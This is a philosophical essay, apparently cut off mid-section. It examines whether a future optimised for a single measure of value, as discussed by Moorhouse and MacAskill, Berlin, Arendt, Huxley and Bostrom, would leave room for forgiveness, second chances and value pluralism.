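# Whether an optimised future leaves room for forgiveness and pluralism

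## The charge against optimised futures, and what it means

Some people plan for humanity's long-run future by first asking which society would be best, and only then how to get there. They aim for an optimised future, a society that scores as high as possible on one measure of how good a society is, such as the total wellbeing of everybody in it. If one society really is better than another, settling for the worse one means that somebody goes without something good, and over a long enough future even a small shortfall adds up. Critics answer that such a society would have no place for forgiving wrongs, for people who live by other values, or for second chances, meaning real opportunities for a fresh judgement after a failure or a wrong.

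The strongest version of the charge applies even to a future in which everyone is safe, healthy and content. Whoever runs that society by a single measure must still decide how to treat a man who cheated his business partner ten years ago, and can consider only how each option affects the total. If the old fraud helps to predict what he will do next, ignoring it would lower the expected total. If letting him back into business would raise the total, he gets back in. Either way, nobody forgives him for his own sake. Likewise, a village that wants to live by a different idea of the good may do so only while it adds to the total, and after that it is treated as a shortfall to correct. The critic thinks that mercy granted only when it raises the total is no longer mercy.

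In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas (2022) makes a version of this complaint about the "optimizing mindset" he finds among computer scientists and economists, who he thinks reduce ethics to prediction and optimisation. He counts mercy among the important values that nobody has a right to. If he is correct, a planner cannot protect mercy just by adding individual rights to the measure.

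The charge bundles together three claims:

1. A society without wrongs has nothing to forgive (the no-wrongs claim).
2. Wrongs remain, but an efficient system never releases the wrongdoer (the no-release claim).
3. A society with one objective treats different values, and dissent, as error (the dissent claim).

Each claim can be true when the other two are false. Only the no-wrongs claim would be true of a federation of monasteries, fishing villages and university towns whose members never cheat or hurt one another. They would have nothing to forgive, but nobody would impose a common goal on them, and they would have good customs for readmitting offenders, even though they had never needed them. Only the no-release claim would be true of an ordinary democracy with many faiths and parties where every employer and landlord consults a register of convictions for the rest of an offender's life.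 Only the dissent claim would be true of a church-run state whose priests absolve thieves every week and whose people forgive each other readily, but whose authorities regard every other religion as a mistake and try to correct it.

Combining the two claims can produce a contradiction, because a society cannot be free of wrongs and also refuse to release its wrongdoers. A critic has to choose which claim to make about a given future.

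### What forgiveness is, and why people might need it

To forgive someone is to stop holding a wrong against them even though they remain responsible for it. Suppose Maria loses her job because someone lied about her to her employer, and her colleague Tom seems to have done it. If it turns out that someone else told the lie, Tom is exonerated. If he told it because a gangster had threatened his children, he is excused, because the lie was wrong but he was not to blame. If a court convicts Tom and the head of state then cancels his sentence, he has been pardoned, but this does not change Maria's view of him. If Maria no longer remembers the lie, she has forgotten it. She forgives Tom only if she still judges that he wronged her without excuse and yet stops holding it against him.

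Luke Russell and Brandon Warmke make most of these distinctions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness* (2026). They add that Maria could forgive Tom and still refuse to see him again, so forgiveness need not bring reconciliation. Most philosophers also think she could forgive him and still want him punished, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness* (2020). Philosophers disagree about what forgiving him would involve. Some hold that she must give up her resentment, others that she must think better of Tom or treat him better, and others that forgiving changes what the two of them owe each other.

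Philosophers also dispute who can forgive. On a common view only the victim can, much as only a creditor can cancel a debt. If so, no court, ministry or computer program can forgive Tom on Maria's behalf, and a social system can only leave room for forgiveness or close it off. The legal scholars Mark Fenwick, Jurcys and Porsdam-Mann (2026), in *The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, & the Future of Criminal Justice*, accept that a state cannot feel forgiveness, but argue that it can build institutions that revise their judgements of people. They borrow from Hegel the figure of the hard-hearted judge, who takes a deed to be the whole truth about its author. Institutions that revise their judgements give people a second chance, whether or not any victim forgives.

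These scholars also give the reasoning behind the no-release claim. Predictive systems draw their authority from patterns in past conduct, so a justice system based only on prediction would risk treating a real change in a person as noise. This is avoidable, however. Fenwick and colleagues observe that a conviction can become less informative after years of lawful conduct, and a good predictor would then give it less weight. Whether efficiency forbids release therefore depends partly on how people change and partly on what the system is meant to do efficiently.

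The no-wrongs claim can look true by definition, because many philosophers hold that only actual moral failings can be forgiven. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, think that people can also forgive someone for letting them down or harming them in ways that were not wrong. On this wider view, people in a society without wrongdoing could still have things to forgive.

In *The Human Condition* (1958), the political theorist Hannah Arendt argues that people cannot do without forgiveness. Plough reprinted the relevant pages as *The Faculty of Forgiving* (2023). For Arendt, to act is to start something among other people without being able to foresee where it will lead or take it back. Without release from the consequences, she writes, our capacity to act would be "confined to one single deed", and we would be like the sorcerer's apprentice who does not know the words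 to stop the spell. Forgiveness is the remedy for not being able to undo an action, and promising is the remedy for not being able to predict its results. Both take at least two people, because nobody can forgive himself.

She then contrasts forgiveness with revenge. Revenge follows a wrong automatically, so people can expect and even calculate it, and each act of revenge leads to the next. A wrong does not determine whether someone forgives it, so forgiveness interrupts the series and, she thinks, nobody can ever predict it. If she is right, a planner who relies on calculation can plan for revenge but not for forgiveness.

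Arendt limits the argument herself in *On forgiveness*, a longer extract from the same book. She writes that forgiveness is for everyday trespasses and does not extend to willed evil. She also treats punishment as the alternative to forgiveness, not its opposite, because both try to end something that could otherwise go on endlessly. If punishment can also close a matter, the argument shows that people need some way to end the consequences of a deed, which is a weaker conclusion than readers usually draw.

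Arendt uses "forgiveness" more broadly than many present-day philosophers do. She says that people need release from what they have done "unknowingly", whereas many philosophers would call blameless ignorance an excuse, which leaves nothing to forgive. This difference matters for the no-wrongs claim because well-meaning people also start things that turn out badly. A world without culpable wrongs would therefore still need release in her sense, unless its people had stopped acting in ways whose results they could not foresee.

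Forgiveness is one part of moral repair, which is what people do after a wrong to restore trust and standing. They acknowledge the wrong, apologise, make amends and sometimes forgive. Margaret Urban Walker's *Moral repair* (2006) starts from the observation that moral philosophers usually ask what one ought to do as if no wrong had yet been done, when people very often have to ask what to do after one. Moral repair places burdens on people even when it succeeds. The victim absorbs a loss that nobody can make good, the wrongdoer bears shame and has to compensate, and the community must vindicate the victim and show that its standards still hold.

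Walker opens with Ariel Dorfman's play *Death and the Maiden*, in which Paulina captures the doctor she believes tortured her. A truth commission is about to investigate the old regime, but only the cases that ended in death, so hers will go unheard. She imagines doing to him everything he did to her, but in the end she demands a full confession in his own handwriting. The real Chilean commission had the same limit, and an official report did not include the testimony of 35,000 torture survivors until 2004. A procedure can be orderly, well aimed and useful and still leave a victim with no one to answer her.

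Trust is the part of this account that most challenges optimisation. In his review of *Moral Repair*, Brad Wilburn (2007) explains that trusting a person involves more than predicting what she will do, because it includes expecting her to behave as she should. A system could forecast Tom's conduct perfectly and admit him everywhere on that basis without repairing anything between him and Maria. Wilburn also complains that Walker says too little about the wrongdoer's character, since an apology is little comfort from someone who is likely to repeat the wrong. Forecasts of the wrongdoer's conduct are therefore relevant to repair.

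### One value or several

Value monism is the view that all value reduces to one kind, such as wellbeing. Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, which can conflict and may have no common measure. Its best-known defender is the British philosopher and historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin (1909–97), who argued for it in essays such as *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) and *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988).

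Berlin thought Western philosophers had mostly assumed that every real question has one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that the true answers all fit together. He denied the last of these. Full liberty for the strong conflicts with equality for the weak. Rigorous justice conflicts with mercy, and a judge cannot give a guilty and pitiable man both in full. Unlike a relativist, Berlin thought the values on each side were real, which is why choosing between them involves a loss.

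Berlin concluded that the idea of a perfect society is incoherent, like a round square, whereas most sceptics say only that perfection is out of reach. A perfect society would realise every genuine value in full, but some genuine values exclude each other. He also feared that people who believe in a final harmony might think almost any sacrifice worth making for it.

Berlin's argument has a gap when applied to optimised futures. An optimiser promises only the best available balance of values, so a conflict between justice and mercy is no obstacle if there is a rate at which to trade one for the other. To close the gap, Berlin must also claim that some values have no such rate. Tasioulas makes this claim with an example. Teaching may suit a person better than surgery, yet there may be no single best profession for her, only several, none worse than the others. If the same is true of whole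 societies, there is no unique optimum to find. A monist will reply that people do make such choices, by asking how much each option contributes to a good life.

Berlin once hedged as well. *The One and the Many*, a review of his work in First Things, quotes him as calling the perfect society incoherent "at any rate in terrestrial terms", though the reviewer remarks that he mostly wrote as if it would be incoherent in heaven too. The hedge matters for a future in which people may have changed the conditions that make today's values conflict.

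Political pluralism is an arrangement in which people with different values live under shared institutions and nobody imposes one set of values on the rest. Whether to support it is a separate question from whether there is one basic value or many. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian and therefore a value monist, argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should be free to try different ways of living because humanity does better when they are. A value pluralist could believe that piety and freedom are both real goods with no common measure, and still conclude that a government has to pick one and enforce it. The political theorist John Gray, writing about Berlin in 1995, treated liberalism as one value system among many, with no special support from the plurality of values.

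### What optimising involves

Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. Its defenders start from the thought that everyone's wellbeing matters equally, and that a good which reaches more people is a greater good. The view is compatible with forgiveness. If grudges make people miserable and second chances let them flourish, the outcome with the greatest sum will include a good deal of forgiveness and many second chances. But the theory doesn't guarantee forgiveness, because under it a forgiving act that lowered the sum would be a mistake.

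Tasioulas criticises a related view, on which the goal is to satisfy as many preferences as possible. Some of his objections, such as that people's preferences may be prejudiced or ill-informed, do not apply to a utilitarian who defines wellbeing as something other than satisfied preferences. His objection to adding up benefits across people still applies, because the total could favour throwing a few people to the lions if enough spectators enjoyed it.

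Optimising is a more general procedure than utilitarianism. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) describes its three parts: a set of decisions open to someone, an objective that scores each decision, and constraints that rule some decisions out. The optimum is the permitted decision with the highest score. In single-objective optimisation, any consideration that the constraints don't protect must be converted into that score or ignored. The objective may combine several goals, but then somebody has to decide how much of one is worth how much of another.

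Forgiveness could enter at any of these points, with different results. A planner who leaves it out will get it only by luck. One who writes it into the objective allows it to be traded against other goals. One who makes it a constraint, say by ruling that no employer may consult a conviction after ten years, protects it from trade-offs, but only up to the minimum the constraint requires. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a developer who must include a minimum number of rent-stabilised flats. The profit-maximising plan tends to contain exactly that number. As an example of a badly chosen objective, they describe a car judged only on safety, which would do best by never leaving its parking space. Similarly, a society that cared only about preventing repeat offences might never let anyone out of prison, and the fault would lie in what it chose to maximise.

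### What the cases can test

Imagined futures are useful for finding out what follows from an assumption. A future that gives every resource to its single best use is the hardest possible test of the dissent claim, and a world with no wrongdoing left is the hardest possible test of the no-wrongs claim. Neither can show that anyone would build such a place. Proposals for governing the long run are closer to practice. They include plans to keep a society's direction open to revision and frameworks that let communities with different values live side by side. These proposals can test whether people who want a very good future must first agree on what it is.

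The no-release claim needs evidence from institutions. Laws that limit the use of old convictions, debts and blacklists show what happens when a state sets a date after which they no longer count. South Africa's exchange of amnesty for truth shows that amnesty differs from forgiveness, though the word "forgiveness" is often used for both, since the state could give up a prosecution without any victim forgiving anybody. Experiments on repeated games, in which the same players meet repeatedly and can retaliate against a bad turn or overlook it, test whether leniency raises the players' own scores. These experiments cannot settle everything Arendt cared about, because a rule that a player fixes in advance is predictable.

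AI systems that are trained on one measure, or that use one to select people, are real examples of optimisation. Researchers can check whether these systems give everyone the same answer, which bears on the claim about dissent, and whether they reject the same person everywhere she applies, which bears on second chances.

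## A future devoted to the single best use of resources

Only a narrow range of futures probably comes close to the best one, according to *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, who write for Forethought, an organisation that studies how advanced AI could shape the long-run future. If instead almost any rich, free and peaceful society were about as good as a society can be, the dissent claim would matter much less, because a planner who wanted the best could let people live as they liked.

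The essay belongs to a series that opens with *Better Futures*, in which MacAskill (2025) compares ensuring that humanity survives with improving the future it gets if it does. In his example, whose figures he says are close to his own views, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and a surviving humanity gets a future 10% as good as it could have been. Removing every threat to survival would gain 2% of the value of the best future (20 percentage points of probability times 10%), while making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72% (80% times 90%). Nearly all of the difference comes from the 10% figure, and *No Easy Eutopia* is the first half of MacAskill's case for it.

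### Measuring a future against the best one

The paper defines a "best feasible" future as one that humanity would reach only if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go. A eutopia, or near-best future, has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible one, and a mostly great future has at least 50%.

The paper defines these percentages using gambles. Extinction counts as 0 and a best feasible future as 1. A future is worth 0.3 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 30% chance of a best feasible future with extinction otherwise. The paper concedes that its conclusion looks odd on this scale. If it is right, one should hope for a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction rather than the certainty of any one of many futures that would seem wonderful to us and would be wonderful in absolute terms. The paper adds that hoping for a gamble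 differs from choosing it, since someone could think it very wrong to take such a risk with other people's lives.

Their test case is a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do nearly anything that doesn't harm others, and they can join any of a wide range of groups and cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. This is political pluralism without poverty or violence, and many people would be content without further improvement.

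Moorhouse and MacAskill list ways in which a future could lose most of its potential value without anyone in it complaining. It might be far too small, since a flourishing galaxy could contain billions of times as much value as a flourishing solar system. Its people might own digital minds when owning them is wrong. They might pursue friendship and achievement when only conscious experience matters, or fill their world with blissful machines when friendship and achievement matter too. Moorhouse and MacAskill take no side on these questions. They argue that there is often no safe option, because whatever a society does about digital minds or distant galaxies will look like a catastrophe from some reasonable moral standpoint.

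The present offers support for this argument, because people with very different values agree that the world has lost a large part of what it could have been. Many religious people think most of humanity follows the wrong faith, environmentalists see the destruction of ecosystems, and socialists see extreme inequality. But a list of possible mistakes doesn't establish how much value would be lost through each one. A society that made a mistake about digital minds might lose 5% of its potential or 95%, depending on how the values of a future's parts combine into the value of the whole.

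### Why adding up value leads to repetition

On a linear view, as the term is used here, the most value a civilisation could achieve grows in proportion to its resources. Total utilitarianism is the standard example. If we divide the future into large parcels of space, time and matter, then on a linear view each parcel adds its own amount to the total, whatever the other parcels contain.

Leaving exact ties aside, one way of arranging a parcel of resources yields more value than any other. Because a parcel's neighbours make no difference to its value, the same arrangement is best for every parcel, and the billionth copy is worth as much as the first. The best possible future therefore repeats that arrangement as many times as the resources allow. Moorhouse and MacAskill leave open what it would be. It might be a planet with a history that lasts an epoch, or a brief experience of bliss on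 a computer the size of a sugar cube. The computer would contain nobody to forgive. The planet's people might quarrel, forgive each other and worship different gods, but every copy of the planet would contain the same quarrels.

On the argument so far, a varied future could still be almost as good as the best one. To show that variety would lose most of the value, the paper adds the premise that value per unit of resources is fat-tailed, meaning that a few uses yield far more than nearly all the others. It points out that wealth, city sizes and scientific citations have this pattern. It also quotes Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, but adds that he probably didn't mean it. In a preliminary survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second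 most intense.

This is thin evidence for a claim about every possible use of a galaxy. City sizes are not a kind of intrinsic value, and people's memories of their best moments are a poor guide to minds unlike ours. The paper's argument from uncertainty is better. If you are 99% sure that the best use of resources is only twice as good as a typical one, but think there is a 1% chance that it is a million times as good, the expected ratio is about 10,000, nearly all of it from the unlikely case. Anyone who cannot rule out a fat-tailed distribution therefore has to take it into account. The weakness of this argument is that the most extreme guess considered determines the answer.

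Linear views also set a very high standard for size. Humanity could affect an estimated 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would have one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future. Common-sense utopia, confined to one solar system, would be far too small to meet this standard, however well its people lived.

### Putting a ceiling on value

On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is much better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people find that absurd, and one response is that value has a ceiling.

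If the ceiling on value applies to the universe as a whole, and the universe contains vast numbers of other civilisations, then humanity's contribution covers only a tiny piece of the curve. A piece that small is almost straight, so the view is linear again in practice. We can instead suppose that the ceiling applies to the difference humanity makes, and that it is low enough for common-sense utopia to get halfway there.

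The answer now depends on how one counts bads, such as lives of suffering. One method subtracts the bads from the goods and applies the ceiling to the result. The other applies a ceiling to the goods and a separate curve to the bads, then subtracts. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future containing 10 units of good and 1 of bad with a future containing 5 units of good and no bad. The curve *x*/(*x* + 1), which starts at 0 and approaches 1, can illustrate the difference. Counted jointly, the mixed future scores higher, at 9/10 = 0.90 against 5/6 = 0.83 for the pure one. Counted separately, the mixed future scores only 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 against the same 0.83, because its extra goods add little near the ceiling while its single unit of bad falls on the steep part of the curve.

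The essay treats counting goods and bads separately as more natural, and shows how strict it is. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star is worth half the maximum, and a civilisation spread across all 10²² stars within reach puts one part in 10²² of its resources to bad use. Those bads add up to one star system's worth. If bads weigh as much as goods, they cancel at least half of the maximum, and the future is no longer mostly great. If bads weigh more, an even smaller share is enough. For comparison, the world's present wealth is about $400 trillion, and one part in 10²² of that is four millionths of a cent. (The essay's footnote gives a smaller sum, apparently by mistake.)

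A planner who counts this way has a reason to prevent wrongs but hardly any reason to help people recover from them. If a man betrays his brother and the brother later forgives him, the hurt still counts as a bad, and the forgiveness adds almost nothing because the value of goods is already near its upper limit. If goods and bads were counted together, the reconciliation could make up for the hurt.

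Joint counting with a low ceiling is the only option under which Moorhouse and MacAskill think a mostly great future is probably easy to reach. They reject it mainly because a tiny addition can change the value of a whole future. If a million galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by galaxies of happiness, the whole would be no better than extinction, yet adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make the future mostly great. They also worry that such a view could favour extinction, if a small chance of a terrible future outweighs a large chance of a good one. These are real difficulties, but separate counting has a similar problem, since one bad star system among 10²² takes a future from nearly perfect to only half as good. Their arguments show that every option has some very strange consequence, but not that joint counting with a low ceiling is the least likely to be true.

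Being unsure which view is right does not clearly make common-sense utopia count as mostly great either. In one of the paper's examples, someone gives equal credence to three views on which it is worth 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8. The average is 0.53, just enough to count as mostly great. But this average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future is equally large on all three views, which need not be the case. The paper compares a cautious option, with a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, with a daring one that has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The cautious option is much better under the simple average. The daring option looks far better if the views are instead matched pair by pair, according to what they seem to agree on.

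### One objective, three different answers

Much of the uniformity in these arguments comes from the shape of the objective. Suppose a planner divides 100 units of resources between two uses, *x* and *y*, such as cities and monasteries, to maximise a single objective. The table gives the best split under each of three objectives, and the share of the top score that two other splits would achieve.

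| Objective | Best split (*x*, *y*) | Top score | Share of top score at 80–20 | Share if everything goes to *x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3*x* + 2*y* | 100, 0 | 300 | 93% | 100% |
| 3√*x* + 2√*y* | about 69, 31 | 36.1 | 99% | 83% |
| *xy* | 50, 50 | 2,500 | 64% | 0% |

With 3*x* + 2*y*, every unit she moves from monasteries to cities gains a point, so she moves them all. With square roots, each further unit of either use adds less than the one before. She stops when one more unit would add the same in both places, which happens when 3/√*x* = 2/√*y*, so *x* is 2.25 times *y*. With *xy*, the score is the area of a rectangle whose sides add up to 100, and the largest such rectangle is a square, so she gives 50 units to each. If she thinks cities matter more and writes 3*x* times 2*y*, the split stays the same, because that only multiplies every score by six.

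All three are single-objective optimisation, so one objective need not lead to one way of life, contrary to what the critic thinks. But the critic still has a point about who decides. Suppose the residents, left to themselves, settle on 80–20. The planner who uses square roots loses about 1% and may as well leave them alone. The planner who maximises *xy*, the objective that most favours variety, loses 36%, which gives her the strongest reason of the three to interfere by moving people into monasteries.

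The example also shows that uniformity doesn't depend on the fat tail. Under 3*x* + 2*y*, a society of nothing but monasteries would get two-thirds of the top score and count as mostly great. Under 300*x* + 2*y*, it would get less than 1%. The best future is uniform in both cases because value is added up, but the fat tail increases the share of value lost by departing from it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Their toy model draws each factor at random between 0 and 1. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 has an average of 0.78 but a product of only 0.021, because of the single low score. With five factors, the product averages about 0.03. One future in a thousand reaches 0.48, and only about 1.5% reach half of that.

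The pessimism depends partly on treating the factors as independent. A society that gets one thing right may be more likely to get the others right, for example because it is honest or good at noticing mistakes. In the extreme case where all five factors always had the same score, about 13% of futures would have at least half the value of the best.

If a future's value is the product of several factors, uniformity can lower it greatly, but only if diversity is one of those factors. The paper says that a future of happy, free clones could fall far short, and its list of possible catastrophes includes a future of almost identical lives, each "hyper-optimised" for wellbeing. If diversity is morally important, it says, such a future could lose almost all its value. Total utilitarianism also uses a product, the number of lives times their average wellbeing, but gives diversity no weight of its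 own. A critic could add forgiveness as a factor, but would have to score it carefully, because a planner who counted acts of forgiveness would need a steady supply of wrongs to forgive.

MacAskill has since worked out an objective that behaves more like the square roots. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), his draft of joint work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, treats possible experiences as points on a map. Each experience lights up its own point and those nearby, and the more light an area already has, the less value a similar experience adds. In a toy version with nine areas, a world of identical lives can never score more than 6, however many lives it contains, while a varied world can approach 9. The drawback is that the view gives up separability, so the value of a new life depends on which others exist, possibly including those of ancient Egyptians or aliens.

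Pursuing this objective would not leave people alone either. In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill says that eutopia becomes a very narrow target if the view is right. A future full of joyful and highly diverse human lives could still have only a small fraction of the possible value, because it would leave out alien and unfamiliar AI minds. People who valued only human ways of living would be wrong by this measure, however different they were from one another.

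### The case for accepting uniformity

Some utilitarians would say that if repeating one kind of life is best, we should accept it. The classic text on how much is at stake is *Astronomical Waste* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), which starts from the fact that stars are burning with nobody there to use their energy. Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has 10¹³ stars. Advanced technology might draw 10⁴² computing operations a second from each star, and simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ a second. These figures imply that 10³⁸ potential lives are lost for every century that humanity delays settling the supercluster. If only biological humans count, the loss is still over ten trillion potential lives a second.

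Bostrom puts reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so reducing that risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. He shows that wasted resources are a loss on many views, not only those that favour identical lives. He thinks his argument also works for people who value relationships, noble character and individual expression, and even for people who count diversity as a good with declining returns, provided that some other large part of the good does not have declining returns.

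The case for a uniform future also needs the premise that some uses of resources produce more wellbeing than others. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Hedonium* defines the term as the arrangement of the universe's resources that is optimal for producing pleasurable experience, and credits the term to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman. People usually mention filling the universe with hedonium as a horror, but a utilitarian can ask who would be worse off.

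The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a form of this question against MacAskill. In a world where everyone has the same life, the best possible one, adding variety means giving some people worse lives, and nobody gains in return. An outside observer might find the uniform world dull, but nobody who lives there is bored, because a bored person would not have the best possible life. Forethought's draft shows that a utilitarian needs few assumptions to conclude that the uniform world is better. If every life in a varied world of excellent lives were raised to the level of the best one, that would surely be an improvement. The improved world would have exactly the same levels of wellbeing as a world of identical copies of the best life, so if only those levels matter, the two are equally good. The copies are therefore better than the original varied world.

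A utilitarian can also explain why people resist such a future. Variety has nearly always been useful, because it helps people learn and protects them in case they are wrong about what is good. People might therefore favour variety out of a habit that no longer applies when a thought experiment has already counted those benefits.

MacAskill grants that some people think the uniform world is best. He asks them to imagine living a very long life. He thinks most people would choose many wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the single best moment, even if they would never get bored. Utilitarians often say that the boundaries between persons have no deep moral importance, and if so, they should want variety for the universe too. This is a good argument against utilitarians who reason that way, but it is weaker against Thornley, who can reply that someone who chooses variety for their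 own life gets to experience it all, while no one person experiences the variety of the whole universe.

A reader who commented on these replies suggested that if relationships are part of wellbeing, and a friendship with your own clone is worth less than one with somebody else, then the best thing to copy is a whole community. The reader did not find repeated copies of an improved Earth especially disturbing. Someone on one of those Earths could have neighbours who disagree with her, and could wrong and forgive them. If the best arrangement turns out to be a society, then repeating it everywhere is compatible with pluralism within each copy.

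### Where the measure itself may fail

Every percentage in the argument relies on the assumption that for any two futures, either one is better or they are equally good, which philosophers call completeness. Moorhouse and MacAskill say in a footnote that this is a very substantive assumption. Berlin would have rejected it, as would Tasioulas. Suppose that neither a contemplative civilisation nor an adventurous one seems better than the other. If they were exactly equal, a slight improvement to the contemplative one, such as better music, should make it better than the adventurous one. Many people would still be unable to say that it was. In that case the two are incomparable, and the question of whether one has 90% of the value of the other has no answer.

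Some futures could still be ranked even if others were incomparable. Common-sense utopia is better than a world of torture on any sane view, and Erik Carlson has shown that some incomplete rankings still allow measurement. But if enough futures were incomparable, there would be many that no other future was better than. Choosing one of these over another would not mean settling for a worse future, so a planner would have no basis for correcting people who preferred a different one.

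The product model also fails to represent futures worse than extinction. Its factors run from 0 to 1, so the worst possible future is worth about zero, the same as extinction, although a galaxy full of misery would be far worse than an empty one. Allowing negative factors would not fix this, because two negatives multiply to a positive, and a future both cruel and miserable would count as good. MacAskill says that the series concentrates on improving good futures, and elsewhere in the essay the worst futures do get negative values. The omission still matters for anyone who takes the model as a reason to aim high, since a larger future can also contain larger mistakes. Shulman suggested that the same energy could produce as much pleasure as pain. The philosopher Simon Knutsson replies that even so, hardware optimised for pain might take fewer resources or be easier to create. *The Reified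 Referent*, a response to MacAskill by a writer who gives priority to reducing suffering, warns that rewarding variety could push people towards more extreme experiences and away from tranquillity.

The objective might also be slightly wrong. MacAskill quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who imagined a mind that had almost all human values and lacked only boredom. It would spend the rest of time replaying "a single highly optimized experience", so leaving out one value out of hundreds would lose nearly everything worth having in the future.

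Not every small error does so much damage. If a planner believes that value is 3*x* + 2.9*y* when it is really 2.9*x* + 3*y*, she will put everything into the wrong use and still get 97% of what was possible. If value is really *xy*, the same plan gets nothing. Weighting the right goods slightly wrongly may do little harm, but leaving out a good that the others depend on can ruin the result. Errors that compound are also dangerous. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a society that wrongly gives later years less weight. At a discount of 2% a year, losses several centuries away count for almost nothing, so its people would accept a benefit next year in exchange for a loss half as large in each of those distant years. Over a million years, the losses would add up to about half a million times the benefit.

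An even split would protect the planner from the worst of these errors. Dividing her 100 units equally achieves the maximum value if value is *xy*, and 83% of the maximum if it is 3*x* + 2*y*. So a planner who doubts her own objective has a reason to keep several ways of life going, even if she is a value monist. The protection weakens as the tail gets fatter, because the resources given to each use that turns out to be nearly worthless are mostly wasted.

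### What the authors recommend

Moorhouse and MacAskill write that a society which reached so narrow a target "must have deliberately optimised towards it", but they do not call for choosing the best use of resources and making everyone adopt it, as a critic might think. Their essay is about which futures would be valuable, and they say that a linear view of value is compatible with a ban on reckless gambles. MacAskill adds that the series is not a call to maximise the good by whatever means. He writes that committing now to one vision of the ideal future would be "a great mistake", because we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like. He would rather aim for viatopia, an intermediate state from which society could find its way, and the next essay in the series is about whether people with different values could get most of what they want by compromise. The list of possible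 catastrophes includes a society so anxious to avoid moral error that it becomes overbearing and paranoid and stifles the freedom it needs to improve.

MacAskill argues against committing to one vision because we don't yet know which is best. If a later society became confident that it had found the best use of a parcel of matter, that argument would no longer apply. The society would need another reason to leave the monasteries standing, such as a limit on what people may do to each other in pursuit of a better outcome. *No Easy Eutopia* leaves room for such limits but doesn't argue for any.

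## A world with no wrongdoing left to forgive

A planner using a measure that allows almost no bads would want a society in which nobody wrongs anybody. Two imagined societies come close. The World State in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) does so mainly by changing what people want, and the "solved world" in Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) does so by giving people nearly everything they could need. If the no-wrongs claim is a serious complaint, both societies should lack something valuable because they leave so little to forgive.

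### Conditioning, soma and islands

The World State grows its citizens in bottles, sorts them into castes and conditions each caste to enjoy its work. Late in the novel Mustapha Mond, who rules Western Europe, defends this system to John, a young man who grew up outside it reading Shakespeare. Mond says conditioning leaves people with hardly any temptations to resist. They have no parents, spouses or children, and the state takes great care that nobody loves anybody too much. If something unpleasant happens anyway, the drug soma, which Mond calls "Christianity without tears", calms their anger and reconciles them to their enemies.

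Soma ends resentment, which on some accounts is most of what forgiving involves. But it has the same effect whether the other person has apologised, had a good excuse or plans to do the same thing tomorrow. A woman who takes two tablets after a quarrel never has to decide whether anyone wronged her, and her relationship with the other person is unchanged when the drug wears off.

In *Brave New World*, Bernard Marx gets into trouble along with John and the writer Helmholtz Watson. When he hears that Mond may send him to an island, he blames the other two, falls to his knees and begs for "another chance", and Mond has him sedated and put to bed. Mond then explains that exile is really a reward, because the islands are full of people too independent to fit in anywhere else. Helmholtz chooses the Falklands because he thinks he would write better in bad weather. Mond himself did forbidden research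 when he was young, and his superiors let him choose between an island and a career in government. So the World State can be lenient, at least to a promising offender.

The islands in *Brave New World* let dissenters live among people like themselves, which is more than many real governments have allowed. But nobody on the mainland can hear them, and most have no choice about going. Mustapha Mond, a World Controller, supposes that without the islands he would have to put them all in the lethal chamber. The exiles are better evidence for the claim about dissent than for the claim that no wrongs remain, because their only fault is having ideas of their own.

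Mond also argues that freer people would be worse off, citing an experiment in which the Controllers cleared Cyprus and left 22,000 members of the highest caste, the Alphas, to run it themselves. Within six years they were fighting a civil war, and after 19,000 had died the survivors asked the Controllers to take over again. Even as fiction this is a poor experiment, because the state had conditioned every settler to expect Alpha work and some of them had to do the lower castes' work instead. It shows little about people who grow up as equals.

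John complains to Mond that nothing in the World State "costs enough". He wants God, poetry, danger, freedom, goodness and sin. Mond replies that John is claiming the right to be unhappy, and adds old age, cancer, hunger, typhoid and every kind of pain to the list. John claims them all, but he concedes too much. These things go together only because Huxley combined them. A society could cure typhoid without conditioning anybody, and a person can value the freedom to do wrong without valuing cancer.

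### Purpose in a solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom supposes that humanity develops AI far more capable than people, does so safely, and uses it well. Nobody then needs human effort for any practical purpose, and people can reshape human nature itself. Hammerton (2024), in a review of the book, explains that losing one's job to a machine is the shallow form of redundancy. In the deep form, even self-improvement is redundant, because tiny robots can exercise your body while you sleep and brain editing can give you a skill you never studied.

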